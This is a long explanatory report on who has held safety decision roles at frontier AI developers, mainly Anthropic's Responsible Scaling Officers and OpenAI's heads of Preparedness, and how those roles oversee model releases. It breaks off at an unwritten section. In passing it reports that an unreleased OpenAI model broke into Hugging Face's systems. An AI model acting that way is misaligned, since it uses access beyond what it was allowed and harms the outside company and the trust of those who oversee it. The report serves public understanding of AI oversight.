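# Who has held the designated safety decision roles at frontier AI developers

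## What these roles are and how the record is put together

A small number of companies train the most capable general-purpose AI models, known as frontier models. Many of these companies have published a policy for the gravest dangers such models could bring, such as help with making biological weapons or with large cyberattacks. This policy, usually called a frontier safety framework, sets out which dangerous capabilities the developer tests for, what safeguards those capabilities trigger, and who decides. Companies have assigned particular officers, internal advisory groups and board committees to review the test results and judge whether a model is safe enough to train further or release. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and xAI have all promised, directly or through a parent company, to assign such responsibilities, and they have done so in quite different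 ways.

### Where the roles came from

Anthropic was first, with a policy that took effect on 19 September 2023. It followed an approach that the researcher Paul Christiano and ARC Evals, a group that tested models for dangerous abilities, were developing. Anthropic (2023) committed to pausing training or delaying a release whenever its models advanced faster than its safety measures. It made "a designated member of staff", the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), responsible for ensuring that the company met its commitments. The officer was to report quarterly to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees that helps choose Anthropic's board members.

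OpenAI announced a team called Preparedness the following month and put Aleksander Mądry, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), in charge of it. OpenAI's *Frontier risk and preparedness* gave the team the jobs of tracking catastrophic risks and writing a development policy that would include "a governance structure for accountability and oversight". OpenAI (2023) published a beta version of the policy on 18 December and used it to set up a Safety Advisory Group alongside the team.

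Each company had acted on its own until 21 May 2024, when the UK and Republic of Korea governments announced the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Sixteen organisations signed, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. They agreed to publish a framework before the next summit, in France, to set thresholds above which a risk would be intolerable, and, in extreme cases, not to develop or deploy a model. Under the sixth commitment, they also agreed to build internal accountability, which includes "assigning roles, responsibilities and sufficient resources".

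A company can keep this promise without publicly naming the person or separating them from the staff who build and sell the models. In the seventh commitment, companies also promise public transparency about how they carry out the rest, except for commercial secrets and information that would itself raise risk, but they do not have to announce who holds a post or when that person leaves. All the commitments are voluntary. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written for the research organisation GovAI in early 2026, Williams and Freund counted eleven companies that had adopted frameworks after Anthropic, and noted that lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union had since built on those frameworks.

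### Recommenders, deciders and overseers

In principle, a framework could run almost automatically, with a safeguard switching on when a test score passes a threshold. Anthropic's 2023 policy came close to this in one place: a model would count as showing early signs of self-replication if it succeeded at 50% of a fixed set of tasks. Even then, staff had to pause and use their own judgment to decide whether the test had been too cautious.

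Later thresholds need much more judgement. In version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), one way to cross the threshold for automated research is for AI progress to run at double its previous best sustained pace, provided it is "plausible" that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, which a benchmark cannot establish.

OpenAI first thought that its model Astra might have reached the "Critical" level of cyber capability, the higher of its two danger levels. On 1 September 2026, after gathering more evidence and running more evaluations, it concluded in *Path to Astra* that the model had reached that level. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model at the lower level, "High", needs adequate safeguards before release. A Critical model needs them even during development, and the company is to halt further development until it has specified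 safeguards that meet the Critical standard.

A developer has a motive not to find that its model has crossed a safety threshold. Anthropic has conceded this about its own earlier policy. By Williams and Freund's account of its reasoning, the prospect of very costly measures or a pause gave the company an incentive not to declare thresholds crossed. This is the main reason it matters who makes the decision and whether the same person is also responsible for the launch.

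The people involved can be sorted into three roles. A *recommender* studies the evidence and advises. A *decider* chooses whether to train the model further, release it, strengthen its safeguards or halt. An *overseer* reviews the decision and may have the power to reverse it. A role can belong to one person or to a group, and one person can hold more than one role.

Suppose a company with OpenAI's April 2025 rules has just trained a new model. In biology and chemistry, a model reaches the High threshold if it gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. Testers ask volunteers with basic technical training to work through parts of such a task with the model's help. The results are mixed, as they often would be. The model helps the volunteers past some obstacles but not others. Staff write up what the model can do and what protections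 are in place, and send the file to the Safety Advisory Group.

The group makes recommendations. Its members have to interpret a mixed result, and they conclude that the model has reached High. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, their advice can range from approving deployment to requesting further evaluation or stronger protections. In this case, they ask for better filters on biological questions and another month of testing.

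The file then goes to the company's leadership, which decides whether to accept the advice. A rival has just launched a competing product. The executives reject the extra month, saying the existing filters already reduce the risk enough. The framework forbids releasing a High model without sufficient safeguards, but the executives also decide what counts as sufficient, so they have broken no rule.

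The last role is the overseer, which at OpenAI is the board's Safety and Security Committee. Its members can ask why the executives overruled their own experts, but they can delay a release only if the board has given them that authority and they hear of the decision before the model is out. A framework may leave both points vague. An overseer who learns of a launch afterwards can still criticise it and press for better safeguards, but exposure to the model's risks has already begun.

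Anthropic would make the same judgement differently. Internal experts draft a Risk Report, which the company publishes every three to six months instead of with every release, and colleagues look for its weaknesses. The chief executive and the RSO then make what Anthropic calls "the ultimate determination" and share it promptly with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. If the case relies heavily on marginal risk, the argument that Anthropic's models add relatively little to dangers that other developers' models create anyway, the board and the Trust must also explicitly approve the report. Two people with similar safety titles at OpenAI and Anthropic may therefore have very different powers, and their titles don't reliably show which of them can block a decision.

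The rules also change while people are in office. In August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework after one of its unreleased models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The 2025 wording is therefore a sound guide to the process up to that summer but a weaker one afterwards. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a post of 18 November, describes a safety review that a model must pass before it moves from research to use by employees, and again before it goes to outside customers. The company's determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by the board committee. Outsiders cannot tell from this wording whether the group sees every serious case or only those that somebody chooses to send it.

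### Which posts count

A post or committee seat counts as a designated safety decision role if a framework or the board gives it a stated part, even an advisory one, in decisions on training, deployment or safeguards. A safety research post without such a part does not count, however important the research or senior the researcher.

This leaves out some of the best-known jobs in AI safety, including leading OpenAI's Superalignment team, which worked on how to control AI systems far more capable than people. In its statement for the 2023 UK summit, OpenAI planned to give that work 20% of the computing power it had secured by June of that year, but the plan did not give the team's heads a say over releases. The same statement describes Preparedness as a separate team that identifies and tracks risks.

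In September 2024, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, put Joshua Achiam in charge of the Mission Alignment team, which was meant to promote the company's stated mission. According to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*, OpenAI later moved the team's seven employees to other teams and gave Achiam the title of chief futurist. Neither job is a designated safety decision role. If OpenAI had also given him a seat on its Safety Advisory Group, that seat would count, and leading the team would be a second job held alongside it.

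The rule ignores informal influence. A research head whom the chief executive trusts may well affect more releases than a committee member who never objects. The rule is based on written powers because outsiders can check them and hold a company to them, but have no way to measure trust.

Outside evaluators do not count as role holders either, even when they work closely with a developer. In November 2026 OpenAI announced that staff from four research organisations would become "embedded assessors", after Altman had promised in September that independent evaluators would get "employee-like access". Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that critics found the actual terms much narrower. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seemed free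 to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Better access would make the assessors better informed, but they would still not be role holders, because their announced task is to assess OpenAI's safety claims, not to help decide whether a model is released.

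The same goes for the external reviewers who comment on Anthropic's Risk Reports. Reviewing organisations and individual reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and the individuals must also have no family, romantic or household tie to anyone who works there. This is Anthropic's strictest independence rule, yet it applies to people who can only comment. The governance section of the policy puts no comparable condition on the RSO, who approves development and deployment decisions, which is understandable because an employee could hardly meet it.

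### The facts about each holder, and the evidence for them

Four facts describe a holder's time in a role.

- **Dates.** The day the person took up the role and the day they gave it up, which can differ from the day they joined or left the company.
- **Concurrent posts.** Any other job, inside or outside the company, that the person held while serving. A professorship from which the holder is on leave counts, with the leave noted.
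- **How the term ended.** The holder may have resigned, the company may have abolished the role, or there may have been a *reassignment*: a move of the holder, or of the role's duties or reporting line, to another part of the same company.
- **Stated independence.** What the company or a legal agreement says about the role's separation from those who build and sell the models. This is a claim. The other three facts are the means of testing it.

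The evidence for these facts varies a good deal in quality, and it helps to rank it.

1. Company documents, legal agreements and securities filings come first. They fix titles and powers in words that the company has approved, and a false statement in a filing can have legal consequences.
2. Press reports of internal memos come next. Companies announce appointments more readily than removals, so a leaked memo is sometimes the only evidence of how a term ended.
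3. LinkedIn profiles come last. The holders write them, can change them at any time, and often give the date they joined a company without the date they took up a particular role.

Mądry's start at OpenAI shows how the levels fit together. The company's announcement names him as leader of the new Preparedness team. *Statement of Aleksander Mądry, Head of Preparedness, OpenAI* (Mądry, 2023), which he gave to a United States Senate forum, confirms his exact title as of 6 December. Neither gives the date he joined the company. DIGIT, a technology news site, wrote in October 2023 that he had become a full-time employee about six months earlier, according to LinkedIn, and was on leave from MIT. Someone who relied on the profile alone would date the start of his term as head of Preparedness to about six months before OpenAI announced the team.

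Company documents also need dates, and a company may have several in force at once. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) added a Frontier Governance Framework, which explains how its practices fit new legal requirements, and kept the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach to severe risk.

Ranking sources does not settle every conflict between them. In August 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded the preparedness team in July. OpenAI disputed this and said that the team remained (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). The company's word should carry more weight than an outside account on whether a team of that name exists. Its denial is much weaker evidence that the team still does the work it once did, because the company has an interest in the answer. The record should include both versions until a dated document, such as a revised framework or notice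 of a new appointment, shows which is correct.

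## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officers

Two of Anthropic's co-founders have held the post of Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO). Sam McCandlish served for the first year of the Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, and Jared Kaplan, the company's Chief Science Officer, took over in October 2024. McCandlish's duty at first was to report on whether Anthropic was keeping its commitments. When Kaplan took over, the officer also gained a say, jointly with the chief executive, Dario Amodei, in whether a model was safe enough to train further or release.

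### Version 1.0: a duty to report

The 2023 policy used AI Safety Levels (ASLs), sets of safeguards modelled loosely on the biosafety levels for handling dangerous germs. Anthropic placed its models at ASL-2, which required fairly ordinary protections. A model that substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse, or showed early signs of replicating on its own, would need the much tougher ASL-3 protections.

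Staff had to test for these abilities every three months and whenever a model's "effective compute" had grown fourfold. Effective compute is a measure of training effort that counts better algorithms as well as more computing. If a model set off a warning before the stronger protections were ready, staff had to pause training.

The quarterly reports had to note any deficiencies explicitly, and Anthropic required faster updates after a substantial failure. If, in the worst case, a model passed into the next level during training, the company would lock down access to its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and convene "stakeholders including the CISO [chief information security officer] and CEO" to decide whether to delete them. The RSO might well have taken part in that decision, but the policy didn't guarantee it.

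### Version 2: a joint decision

Version 2.0 took effect on 15 October 2024 and expanded the officer's duties. Two smaller revisions followed, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the process as of May 2025.

The process started with a quick check of whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last one to go through full testing. A model qualified if it had a fourfold rise in effective compute or six months of accumulated improvements after training. A model that met neither criterion needed no more tests unless the Responsible Scaling Officer, who could act alone, ordered them.

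Full testing had to show that the model was unlikely to reach any of the policy's danger thresholds. Staff mapped the ways an attacker might use the model, tested it without its safety training, tried hard to draw out its abilities, and forecast how much the results might improve before the next round. They made this case in a Capability Report and sent it to the chief executive and the RSO, who decided whether it was good enough and settled any questions about deployment. If the two chose to go ahead, they had to share their decision, the report and the feedback on it with the board and the Trust "before moving forward".

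If Anthropic could not show that a model was below a threshold, it had to act as though the model had crossed it. Staff then had to put ASL-3 safeguards in place and submit a second document, the Safeguards Report, to the same two people, arguing that the safeguards met the standard. If the safeguards were late, the two could approve temporary measures that gave the same level of assurance, such as blocking some of the model's answers, and had to tell the board and the Trust what they planned. If temporary measures were impossible too, the company had to withdraw the model or, where the problem was security, delete its weights. Anthropic expected such withdrawals and deletions to be rare.

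The officer also reviewed major deployment contracts, checked whether the work had enough resources, and could limit further training of a model that was just below a threshold. Where the policy was unintentionally ambiguous, staff were to follow the judgement of the officer "or" the chief executive.

Version 2.2 of the policy has no rule for a disagreement between the chief executive and the officer. A joint decision could mean that either person can block a release, which would give the officer a veto over the chief executive. The policy also doesn't specify who appoints the officer, for how long, or who can dismiss them. If the chief executive can dismiss the officer, the officer may have to risk the job to use the veto.

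### What version 3 changed

Anthropic rewrote the policy in version 3.0, effective 24 February 2026, and had revised it four more times by 8 July. Under version 2.2, Amodei and the RSO had to judge whether a model met a standard binding on the company. Under version 3.4, they still decide jointly, but they now review a Risk Report on whether the benefits of going ahead justify the risks. The stricter safeguards for future models have become recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic aims to follow but won't promise to follow alone. The officer therefore has more discretion, and a failed safety case no longer leads automatically to a particular safeguard.

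The two executives must now share their decision with the board and the Trust "promptly" after approving a Risk Report, whereas version 2.2 required them to do so before acting on the decision.

The overseers gained a veto over decisions that rely on marginal risk, but version 3.4 does not assign anyone to judge when that argument plays "a major role". The RSO makes judgement calls on how to interpret the policy, so the RSO may help decide whether a decision needs approval while also being one of the two people making it.

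Because Risk Reports are not tied to releases, Anthropic can release a model between two of them. It must then publish a separate analysis if the model is significantly more capable than the models it has already analysed. For some powerful models that only employees use, it must publish the analysis within 30 days of recognising the risk, and the next Risk Report must review the decision to start using them. The RSO still approves "relevant" decisions in the meantime. The rules for these separate analyses include no step for the board or the Trust.

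The Trust gained some powers of its own in version 3.2, in April 2026. It can require an external review of a Risk Report even if the officer and the chief executive see no need for one, and it approves the choice of reviewers. Anthropic must also brief it regularly.

### How staff report breaches

In 2023 Anthropic promised that, by the time it reached ASL-3, staff would have a way to report breaches of the policy, anonymously if they wished. Under version 2.2 these reports went to the RSO, who had to tell the board promptly about any breach that posed a material risk but could leave minor ones for a quarterly summary. Staff could take complaints about the RSO's conduct to a member of the board.

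An employee who thought a release had broken the rules therefore had to report it to the officer, who was one of the two people who had approved it. It was not clear that a complaint about the decision counted as a complaint about the officer's conduct.

Version 3.4 partly fixes this. Staff can choose who receives their report. The options must include at least one executive who does not report to the RSO and, if the report concerns the RSO, at least one director. Anthropic must investigate promptly, protect the employee from retaliation, and update the board every quarter on all reports, including those it could not substantiate. Roughly once a year, an outside firm checks whether Anthropic followed its procedures, but not whether its decisions were right.

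Version 3.4 of the Responsible Scaling Policy requires Anthropic to give the full Risk Report to at least 200 employees, while other staff with regular clearance get a lightly redacted copy. Until July, the policy gave all staff with regular clearance access to the full text. Anthropic attributed the change to its growth and the sensitivity of some of the material.

### McCandlish's and Kaplan's terms

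McCandlish was both chief technology officer and RSO. According to AI Productivity, a website about AI tools, he remained chief technology officer when Kaplan succeeded him as RSO. In October 2025, a year after leaving the safety post, he became chief architect. The website is a weak source by the ranking used here. Anthropic's changelog confirms the date of the new policy and the officer's wider duties but does not name the officer. The handover was a reassignment as defined earlier, since the duties passed from one serving executive to another.

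AI Productivity also reports lapses that Anthropic admitted from the policy's first year, when McCandlish was Responsible Scaling Officer. Staff had finished evaluations three days late, the procedures for documenting results were unclear, and the standard tests had missed some possible improvements. Anthropic judged that the lapses had posed minimal risk, which is plausible for a three-day delay in a three-month cycle. The weaker tests could matter more, because a test that fails to draw out a model's full abilities can place it below a threshold it has crossed. The 2023 policy had warned against underestimating models in this way.

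The policy required the RSO to report such failures to the board and the Trust, so Anthropic did more than it had to by publishing them. In version 2.0, Anthropic also extended the interval between full assessments from three months to six, saying that the shorter interval had pushed teams to test often rather than thoroughly. This explanation is reasonable, though the longer interval also made a late evaluation less likely to count as a breach.

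The policy's most consequential decision up to that point came during Kaplan's term, in May 2025, when Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards for the first time with the release of Claude Opus 4. The rules then in force required Amodei and Kaplan to make the final determination together. The company had to apply the stronger safeguards whenever it could not rule out that a model had reached a threshold. Kaplan should therefore have shared in the decision, but his actual part in it is unconfirmed, including what he argued and whether he and Amodei disagreed.

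Anthropic had changed the ASL-3 security standard earlier that month. Version 2.2 of the policy, effective 14 May, excluded sophisticated insiders (employees with access to the systems that process model weights) from the attackers the company had to be able to stop. The earlier wording had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders under a state's control. Anthropic reasoned that the biological threat came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and they were more likely to get one by tricking the public version than by stealing the weights. Under the policy, the chief executive and the RSO propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust. If Anthropic followed that rule, Kaplan helped to narrow the standard in the same month that he had to judge whether the company met it. The reasoning may be sound, but outsiders cannot easily tell whether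 Anthropic would have passed under the older wording.

Kaplan is the last known RSO, but whether he still holds the post is also unconfirmed. Version 3.4 of the policy requires Anthropic to keep an RSO but doesn't name one. Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* lists the "CSO" among those who can veto a major advance, where the policy lists the RSO. Kaplan was Chief Science Officer, so this is consistent with his holding both jobs in early 2026, but it may just be a slip.

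Anthropic advertised a second post, Head of Responsible Scaling, in October 2024. It is unclear whether the company filled it. Holden Karnofsky clearly influenced the policy, but that does not show that he held the post. According to Mowshowitz, he argued for the changes in version 3 and had not been at Anthropic when it made the original commitments.

### Dropping the unilateral pause

The best-known change in version 3.0 was that Anthropic dropped its commitment to stop training whenever its safeguards fell behind, regardless of what competitors did. Kaplan defended the decision to *Time* magazine. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes him as saying the company didn't feel that "it made sense for us to make unilateral commitments" while competitors were "blazing ahead".

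The policy argues that a careful company could leave the world less safe by stopping, because the danger to the public depends on what all developers do. If the others carried on, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its chance to do safety research on the most advanced models.

Earlier versions had exceptions too. In 2023 Anthropic allowed itself to loosen the rules in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state racing towards a catastrophe. In version 2.2 it reserved the right to lower its safeguards if a competitor passed a threshold without equivalent protection, provided it admitted the overall danger and pressed the US government to act. Version 3.4 keeps part of the old promise. If Anthropic has clear evidence that it alone has, or will soon have, a model able to automate AI research, it will delay until it can make a strong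 argument that it has contained the risk. It will also delay if all its competitors at that level have strong safety measures and its own fall short. Anthropic concedes that it often won't have enough information to tell whether either condition is met.

Critics objected mainly to the broken promise. Mowshowitz credits Anthropic with announcing the change before it had to break its word in practice. But he argues that people had relied on the commitment, and that withdrawing it made it harder for other companies and governments to trust Anthropic or coordinate with it. In his second post, he adds an objection from the commenter aysja, who argues that if Anthropic does not trust itself to measure the abilities that would trigger a pause, its attempt to govern itself has not worked.

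Kaplan makes a strong case against pausing alone but a less convincing answer to Mowshowitz, because Anthropic already had competitors in 2023 and had considered them. Anthropic wrote in its first policy that just because other companies' language models pose a catastrophic risk "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to", and gave avoiding a "race to the bottom" as the reason. The company has since changed its mind. It had grounds to do so, since governments had acted slowly and developers had not agreed on how dangerous the models were, but people who relied on the first version could not have known that it would.

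In place of the pause, Anthropic now publishes safety goals and grades itself on them. One goal, dated 19 February 2026, was to build an internal method at least as good as the hundreds of outsiders in its reward programme at finding ways round its biological and chemical weapons filters. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company completed it on 6 October, almost three months early, after comparing an automated system with the results of reward programmes run between April and September. The early finish is some evidence that public goals get work done, but they cannot stop a release, and Anthropic itself set this goal and judged whether it had met it.

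### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

The RSO and the chief executive answer to a board, and the Trust is meant to choose most of its members. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a kind of Delaware company whose directors may weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' profits. Its purpose is to develop advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. The law doesn't determine who the directors are, and Anthropic created the Trust to influence that. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Morley, Berger and Simmerman, 2023) describes a body of experts whose power to elect directors would grow over time to cover a majority of the board. All three advised Anthropic as outside counsel, so their account is informed but not neutral.

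On 14 April 2026, the Trust appointed Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, to Anthropic's board. Anthropic announced that this gave the Trust's appointees a majority. The business ethics professor Ewan Kingston says the Trust "kinda" elects a majority.

Anthropic filed the prospectus for its stock market listing on 26 October. According to this *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the Trust holds a special Class T share that lets it elect and remove directors who will together make up a majority of the board. The trustees are supposed to be independent and have no financial interest in the company.

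Neil "Buddy" Shah, a global health leader, chairs the Trust. The trustees choose at least some of their own colleagues, including Ben Bernanke, the former head of the US Federal Reserve. Shah called the legal and international affairs experience of another trustee, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, "invaluable". Anthropic later announced that Cuéllar would become its Chief Global Affairs Officer. The prospectus describes trustees as financially disinterested, which a company executive can hardly be, so he could not do that job and still fit the description.

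The Trust cannot directly overrule a particular release or remove the people who approve it, apart from its veto when marginal risk is central to the case. As NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out, it cannot dismiss Amodei. It would have to persuade the directors it elected to dismiss him, or replace them with others who would. This could work against a chief executive who ignored safety for months, but it is a slow response to a launch planned for next week.

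The founders also limit its power. A company that the seven co-founders own together will hold 50.1% of the votes on matters that go to a general shareholder vote and in electing the remaining directors. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports that each continuing founder gets one vote on how to use them. Kaplan and McCandlish, the only two people known to have served as RSO, are both members and so have two of the seven votes. At the end of September 2026, Kaplan held about 242 million Class A shares and McCandlish about 243 million, including certain stock options.

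Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the prospectus as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the Trust. He thinks the founders will largely run Anthropic for as long as enough of them stay, and the Trust will take over after that. He also thinks the Trust looks like a good governance body but not one built to judge AI safety. Its membership lends this view some support, since Bernanke's expertise is in economics and Shah's is in global health. The trustees can hire outside reviewers to make up for this, but they would first have to recognise which Risk Reports need a closer look.

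Fortune (2026), reporting on a Harvard Law paper by Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter, counts only three for-profit companies that have ever installed guardians of a mission with power over investors. One arrangement failed spectacularly, another had already broken down once, and the third is Anthropic's. The other two cases are not encouraging, though three are too few to predict much.

The prospectus warns investors that the public purpose could lead Anthropic to delay or abandon opportunities, even if that lowers the share price. But Mowshowitz writes that the document plays down both the danger and the company's willingness to bear real costs for safety, and that it makes any slowing of AI development depend on the whole industry. That condition is close to the position Kaplan defended in February.

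The board has also set up a safety and risk committee. Its members are Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, a former White House official under Donald Trump, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. Neither works for Anthropic, unlike the RSO and the chief executive. The nominating committee, however, includes Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and the chief executive's sister. Nasdaq usually requires such a committee to be independent, but Anthropic used an exemption it has because the Trust controls a majority of the board. Version 3.4 of the scaling policy, which is older than the prospectus, sends Risk Reports to the board and does not mention a safety committee, so any formal approval under that version is still up to the full board.

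## OpenAI's heads of Preparedness

OpenAI's Head of Preparedness leads the work of measuring how dangerous a model could be and recommending safeguards, while OpenAI's management decides on releases. Unlike Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, the head has never had a joint say in those decisions. Three people have held the post since October 2023. Each moved to other or narrower work within a year, and it is unclear whether the latest, Dylan Scandinaro, still has the title.

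| Holder | Term | Work afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Aleksander Mądry | October 2023 to July 2024 | Research on AI reasoning at OpenAI |
| Joaquin Quiñonero Candela | July 2024 to about 24 March 2025 | Intern on a healthcare team at OpenAI |
| No announced holder | About 24 March 2025 to 3 February 2026 | |
| Dylan Scandinaro | Announced 3 February 2026; end unclear | Risks of self-improving AI at OpenAI, reportedly from mid-2026 |

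### The job under the 2023 framework

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) gives the duties to the Preparedness team as a whole and reserves none for its head. The team tracked four risks: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; persuasion; and model autonomy, which includes a model's ability to copy itself or do AI research without people. It looked for harm that could reach hundreds of billions of dollars, or kill or severely injure many people.

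Staff graded each danger from low to critical and recorded the grades on a Scorecard. Testers first tested a model without its protections and tuned for the particular misuse, to see the worst it could do, then repeated the tests with the protections restored. OpenAI could release a model only if it scored medium or lower with its protections on, and could develop it further only if it scored high or lower. The team had to repeat the tests whenever effective compute more than doubled, a lower threshold than Anthropic's fourfold increase.

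Every month the team sent the Safety Advisory Group, management and the board a report of its results and any protective steps it proposed. The team could also request changes to the framework, provided it set out the evidence on both sides.

OpenAI included a worked example in which the Preparedness team discovers a much better way of prompting a model and now forecasts that cyber risk will reach critical within six months, when the next model finishes training. The team reports this and asks the Safety Advisory Group to handle the case urgently. The group accepts the evidence and the chief executive agrees, so OpenAI may not continue training that model until protections bring the expected risk down to high. The board could overrule the decision but doesn't.

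If the chief executive had disagreed, the team could have taken no further step, but the board would have had the same report and could have reversed his decision. This was the closest the post came to independence, though management could make the monthly report less frequent. Management could also replace the team's head. OpenAI promised to consult the board about appointments to the Safety Advisory Group but made no similar promise about the head of Preparedness.

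### What changed in April 2025

Version 2 of the framework, dated 15 April 2025, mentions neither a Preparedness team nor its head. It describes the evidence but doesn't specify who gathers it. A Capabilities Report gives the results of automated tests. Each test has a score, set in advance, that suggests a model may have reached a danger threshold. A Safeguards Report lists the ways harm could occur, the protection against each, how well it works, and how much risk remains. The Safety Advisory Group can ask for slower and more expensive checks, such as laboratory studies, before it advises the chief executive or someone he designates.

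OpenAI has dropped the Preparedness team's monthly report. In 2023 the board was to receive the documents automatically, whereas now its committee may require reports from management. The head of Preparedness therefore lost the only routine way to put an unwelcome finding before the board, but can still use the procedure for raising concerns that is open to every OpenAI employee.

Some of the team's tasks shrank too. In 2023 it managed safety drills, which OpenAI meant to hold at least once a year to rehearse for emergencies. OpenAI has since given drills a lower priority and prefers to have people attack its safeguards continuously. It also narrowed its promise to test versions of a model tuned for misuse. Testers now use a version that rarely refuses, and tune it further only when outsiders will have enough access to do the same, such as when OpenAI releases the weights. Steven Adler, a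 former OpenAI safety researcher, welcomed the new framework overall but accused the company of quietly reducing this commitment.

After April 2025 the post barely qualifies as a designated safety decision role, because its link to the framework comes from OpenAI's recruitment notices. OpenAI advertised in December 2025 for someone to lead the technical strategy and execution of the framework, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI hiring senior preparedness lead as AI safety scrutiny grows* (2025). A notice online in June 2026 described a Preparedness team that forecasts model capabilities, keeps safeguards on track, and sets targets for other teams by maintaining the framework. These duties are substantial, but a company can rewrite a job description more easily than a published safety policy, and outsiders might not notice the change.

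### Mądry and Candela

Mądry had been in charge for two months when OpenAI published the first framework. He held the post concurrently with his MIT professorship, from which he was on leave. For roughly the last two months of his term, he also sat on the board's new Safety and Security Committee, which oversaw the safety decisions he advised on.

In July 2024 OpenAI moved him to research on AI reasoning, which involves training models to work through a problem in steps before answering. The company did not publicly announce the move, but the technology news site The Information reported it. The move came days before a group of US senators wrote to Sam Altman with questions about safety at OpenAI, but there is no evidence that the two events are connected.

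The move took Mądry from testing dangerous abilities to research that could increase them. OpenAI wrote in version 2 of the framework that advances in reasoning had let it release better models more often, and that it therefore needed faster tests. Mądry, a machine-learning professor, might well have preferred the new job, and nothing suggests that he softened any result in the old one. But his successors could see that the managers who received their findings also controlled where they would work next.

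Candela, an experienced manager of machine-learning teams, took over the same month. Tejal Patwardhan, a younger colleague, ran the team day to day. Candela's term ended quietly, much as Mądry's had. On 14 April 2025 he wrote on LinkedIn that three weeks earlier he had become an intern on a team working on healthcare uses of AI. He had not written code at work for 11 years and wanted to build things again.

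LinkedIn is the weakest kind of source used here, but the holder was describing his own move, and an OpenAI spokesperson confirmed that he was working in other areas. The date is less certain than the move because "three weeks" may be a round figure. He said he wanted the change, and the healthcare team's work is far removed from research on the most capable models, so his reassignment raises less of a conflict than Mądry's. It still left OpenAI without a named head, which the public learned from his post rather than from the company.

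The spokesperson also said that Candela had been closely involved in preparing the new framework, which does not mention his job.

Several press accounts leave him out. Fortune (2025) calls Mądry the "previous head of preparedness" in its report on the December advertisement. Mint's *'Things to move fast'*, on Scandinaro's appointment, goes straight from Mądry's reassignment to the search for a new head. The Hans India's *OpenAI Appoints Dylan Scandinaro as Head of Preparedness to Strengthen AI Safety* describes Scandinaro as replacing Mądry. It also dates the creation of the post to late 2025, two years after Mądry gave it as his title in his statement to the Senate forum.

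The post was empty for about ten months, after two reassignments. These accounts suggest that it was empty for a year and a half, after only one. The shorter gap reflects better on OpenAI, but the second reassignment makes the post look less stable.

### Ten months without a named head

In April 2025, an OpenAI spokesperson said that the company, which then had no head of Preparedness, had consolidated governance under the Safety Advisory Group and spread the technical work across several teams handling capabilities, evaluations and safeguards. OpenAI had therefore already divided up preparedness work more than a year before the *Financial Times* reported that it had disbanded the team.

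On 14 April OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a safety report, on the grounds that it was not a frontier model. Version 2 of the framework, published the next day, covers every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release and leaves doubtful cases to the Safety Advisory Group. The *Financial Times* reported that month that OpenAI had cut the time for safety tests from months to days. OpenAI replied that its practices remained rigorous. Neither episode can fairly be blamed on the vacancy, since Candela had left only a few weeks before and the shorter tests probably began while he was still in charge.

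The most important safety decision of the period came in July, when OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, a system that could browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer. OpenAI treated it as High in biology and chemistry, a level it had never before applied to a model. The company acknowledged that it had no definitive evidence the system could help a novice enough to reach the threshold, but chose the High level as a precaution. It therefore had to meet the High standard for security and for protection against misuse.

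This counts in OpenAI's favour. The evidence was ambiguous, a lower rating would have been cheaper, and the company chose the more cautious course with no head of Preparedness to argue for it. Perhaps the advisory group and the specialist teams were enough. Still, this was one decision, and it is unknown who argued for caution inside the company. Outsiders also can't learn much from it about the rest of the head's work. Forecasting a danger six months ahead or starting safeguards early leaves no public trace when it goes well. A gap in that work might not show until a model was ready before its safeguards.

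OpenAI advertised the post only in late December 2025, about nine months after Candela left. Fortune reported that Altman wrote that models were "starting to present some real challenges". He wanted someone who could help defenders use the best cyber tools while keeping those tools from attackers, do the same for biology, and gain confidence that systems able to improve themselves were safe to run. These concerns match the three areas that version 2 of the framework tracks.

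Mint describes the job more broadly, as reducing harms including those to mental health, and links the search to criticism from former staff and to lawsuits over teenage suicides. Mental health is not one of the framework's tracked areas. If Mint is right about the advertisement, the new head's publicly stated duties would have gone well beyond the severe risks the post was named for.

### Scandinaro's appointment

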